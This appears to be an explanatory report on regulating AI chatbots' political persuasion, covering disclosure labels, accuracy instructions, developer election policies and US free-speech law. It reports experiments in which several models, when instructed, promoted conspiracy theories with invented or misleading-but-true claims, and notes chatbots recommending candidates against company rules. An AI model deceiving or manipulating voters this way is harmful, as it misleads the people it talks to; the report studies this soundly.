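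The AI Act also requires invisible marks that let software recognise AI-generated content. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). These marks may help trace a fake recording of a candidate, but they don't help someone judge an answer from a chatbot they already know is an AI.

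The US ruling on AI voices followed calls in New Hampshire that imitated Joe Biden and urged people not to vote in the state's 2024 primary. In that ruling, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and phone services, decided that an existing law on automated calls covered AI voices. But in 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of that law. The commission's ruling would apply to calls an AI volunteer makes to voters, but not to spoken conversations that voters start with ChatGPT.

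More than 20 US states have passed laws on AI-generated election content. Most deal with deepfakes, such as a fake video of a candidate admitting to a crime. A written answer that gives one side's best evidence and leaves out the other's isn't a deepfake, even if it misleads more people.

### Do AI labels reduce persuasion?

Laws that require AI labels may inform people without making them harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told each reader, at random, that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author.

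Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points. With the AI label, it rose by 0.1 points more than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by 1.0 point less than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Neither difference was statistically significant. Compared with no label, the AI label is therefore unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the average rise. The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

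Although about 95% of those who saw the AI label correctly believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label, the label didn't change how much the message persuaded them.

The result may not apply to every label. The label in this study described the AI as an expert, which could have offset any distrust. The policies were also unfamiliar to most people, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. Among older readers, the AI label did reduce support by about 3 points compared with the human label.

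*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought its source was less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues caution that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their opinions. An AI label could therefore make the source seem less competent without changing how much the message persuades people.

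### The right to know and protection from influence

People can have a right to know that they are talking to a machine even if knowing doesn't change their minds. A voter might not want to spend half an hour arguing with software or tell a campaign's chatbot about a burglary at home. A label that helps the voter make these choices is useful whether or not it makes the chatbot less persuasive.

Researchers can test whether a disclosure rule informs people by asking them who or what they were talking to and who had instructed it. Testing whether the rule protects people from influence requires measuring their opinions and, as with warnings, whether they get better at telling true claims from false ones.

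The two aims may call for different disclosures. In the British experiment with the chatbot's instructions, a label reading only "AI" made no meaningful difference, while a card quoting the instructions halved the change in opinion. Article 50 requires something closer to the label. That may satisfy users' right to know that they are dealing with a machine, but they also have reason to want to know what it was told to do.

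### Instructing a model to be accurate

A chatbot can still make false claims under a disclosure rule. An accuracy rule would restrict the claims themselves. Costello and colleagues tested a simple version as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about.

In three of the experiments, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers removed that permission and told GPT-4o always to use accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale, and how many of the AI's factual claims in favour of the theories an automated fact-checker rated false. (GPT-5.2, which the fourth experiment also included, behaved very differently.)

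| Experiment and model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
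| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it promoted the theories about as well as it argued against them. In the first experiment, people thought the AI's arguments were stronger when it promoted a theory, and their trust in AI rose more. But more people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory (16%) than when it promoted one (7%).

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds without significantly weakening the arguments against the theories. One reason is that the AI did not try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard version.

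The size of this reduction is uncertain because the researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The AI's advantage when arguing against the theories is more certain because the researchers randomly decided which side it would take within the third experiment.

The accuracy instruction did not remove the effect of promotion, partly because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, it could truthfully report that burglary has doubled on one street while leaving out that it has halved across the city. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find no errors. Promotion still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims.

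GPT-5.2 mostly resisted instructions to mislead, although nobody had told it to be accurate. When instructed to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The other three models in the fourth experiment tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but not all had done so.

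The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 9 points for any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. That caution may protect them less in an election, because votes are secret.

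Most of the theories were false, which limits what the results show about political arguments in general. An accuracy instruction makes it harder to argue that the moon landing was a hoax because little true evidence supports that claim. But a chatbot arguing for more police or more youth clubs could find plenty of accurate evidence. An accuracy rule might therefore do little to reduce its influence, and would still let it leave out the other side's evidence.

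### What AI developers allow

AI companies already set rules for political uses of their products. The table compares the rules several companies had published by the 2026 US midterms. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their policies as of June, according to Tech Policy Press.

| Company | Campaigns and advertisers | Ordinary political questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No mass campaign messaging, campaign chatbots for the public or political advertisements | ChatGPT should be objective by default and not hide relevant facts |
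| Anthropic | No deceptive campaigns or voter targeting, but other campaign content is allowed | Claude should treat different viewpoints with equal depth |
| Google | Advertisers must disclose who paid and any synthetic content | Gemini provides official voting information |
| Meta | Labels for AI-generated content in advertisements | No published election safeguards for its chatbot |
| xAI | No clear election policy | No clear election policy |

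OpenAI has some of the strictest rules for campaigns. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit a chatbot that argues for a candidate to voters, even if all its claims are true. A campaign also can't use OpenAI's products to write tailored messages for groups of voters, even if a person checks each message before sending it. But it can ask for help with a speech the candidate will deliver. The company says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

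Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described a ban on all political campaigning and lobbying. The company narrowed the ban in its *Usage policy update* (2025) after users complained that it also prevented legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The newer rules focus on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported how two models responded to 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations with people trying to run covert influence operations, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet 90%. These tests measure how well a model follows Anthropic's policy under particular prompts. A high score on one test doesn't guarantee resistance in another. In the conspiracy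 experiments, the slightly older Opus 4.6 promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

Google's published rules cover advertisements and official voting information in more detail than they cover what Gemini may argue. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, describes a "paid for by" notice on election advertisements, a ban on misleading people about how, when and where to vote, and invisible watermarks for AI-generated media.

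Companies can also change these rules without a vote or a public hearing. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess severe risks from its models. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's election rules still restrict campaigns, but they don't replace tests of how persuasive a new model is.

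A company's rules apply only to people who use its products. A campaign that can't use ChatGPT to argue with voters can choose a company with looser rules, or modify an open model and run it on its own computers. A chatbot may also fail to follow the rules its company sets for it. The day before the midterms, McQue reported that chatbots were still recommending candidates.

### Who decides what is true?

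US courts strongly protect political speech, even when it is false, which could limit laws requiring political chatbots to be accurate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection simply because it is false. In 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content.

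A dispute in Ohio shows why judges are wary of laws against false campaign statements. In 2010, an anti-abortion group planned billboards accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for a health care law, and the two sides disagreed about whether it would fund abortions. Driehaus complained to a state commission under a law against false statements about candidates, and the billboard company refused to display the message. The commission could begin judging a disputed interpretation of the health care law in the middle of a campaign. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's false-statement law in 2016.

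The problem is smaller for questions with an official answer. The Supreme Court indicated in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A rule against giving the wrong polling date doesn't require anyone to judge a party's policies. The claim "crime has doubled" is harder to judge than a polling date but easier than a policy. People can check it against police figures, but they may disagree about which crimes and years to count.

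Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's words have the same protection as a person's. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other courts agree, a law regulating chatbots could still affect the rights of the people who build them or read their answers.

Supporters of accuracy rules can reply that a developer's rule for its own product isn't a government ban. The US Constitution's free-speech guarantee restricts the government, not private companies. A newspaper can refuse to print a false crime figure without stopping anyone else from printing it, and a developer can instruct its chatbot not to invent evidence. Costello and colleagues tested this kind of rule in their experiments.

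This reply doesn't settle who decides what is accurate. A newspaper has competitors and named editors, while a few companies run chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. If one of those companies taught its chatbot a mistaken view of a disputed fact, it could mislead far more people than a local newspaper could. A government could also press companies to adopt "accuracy" rules that favour its own version of events.

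The conspiracy experiments can't show how a model instructed to be accurate would handle claims that are true but widely disbelieved, because the automated fact-checker rated only 2% of the participants' theories as true. A model that relied on official statements might wrongly argue against a real scandal before reporters had proved it. A developer could reduce this risk by telling the model to state its uncertainty and cite its sources, and by letting outside researchers test it on claims whose truth emerged later.

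Disclosure laws avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has to rule on whether a political claim is true. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, the requirement that advertisements identify their sponsors. A law that made campaigns reveal their chatbots' instructions might still face a challenge, since instructions contain more than a name. But a court enforcing it would have to decide what a campaign had told its chatbot to do, which is much easier to establish than whether a health care law funds abortions.
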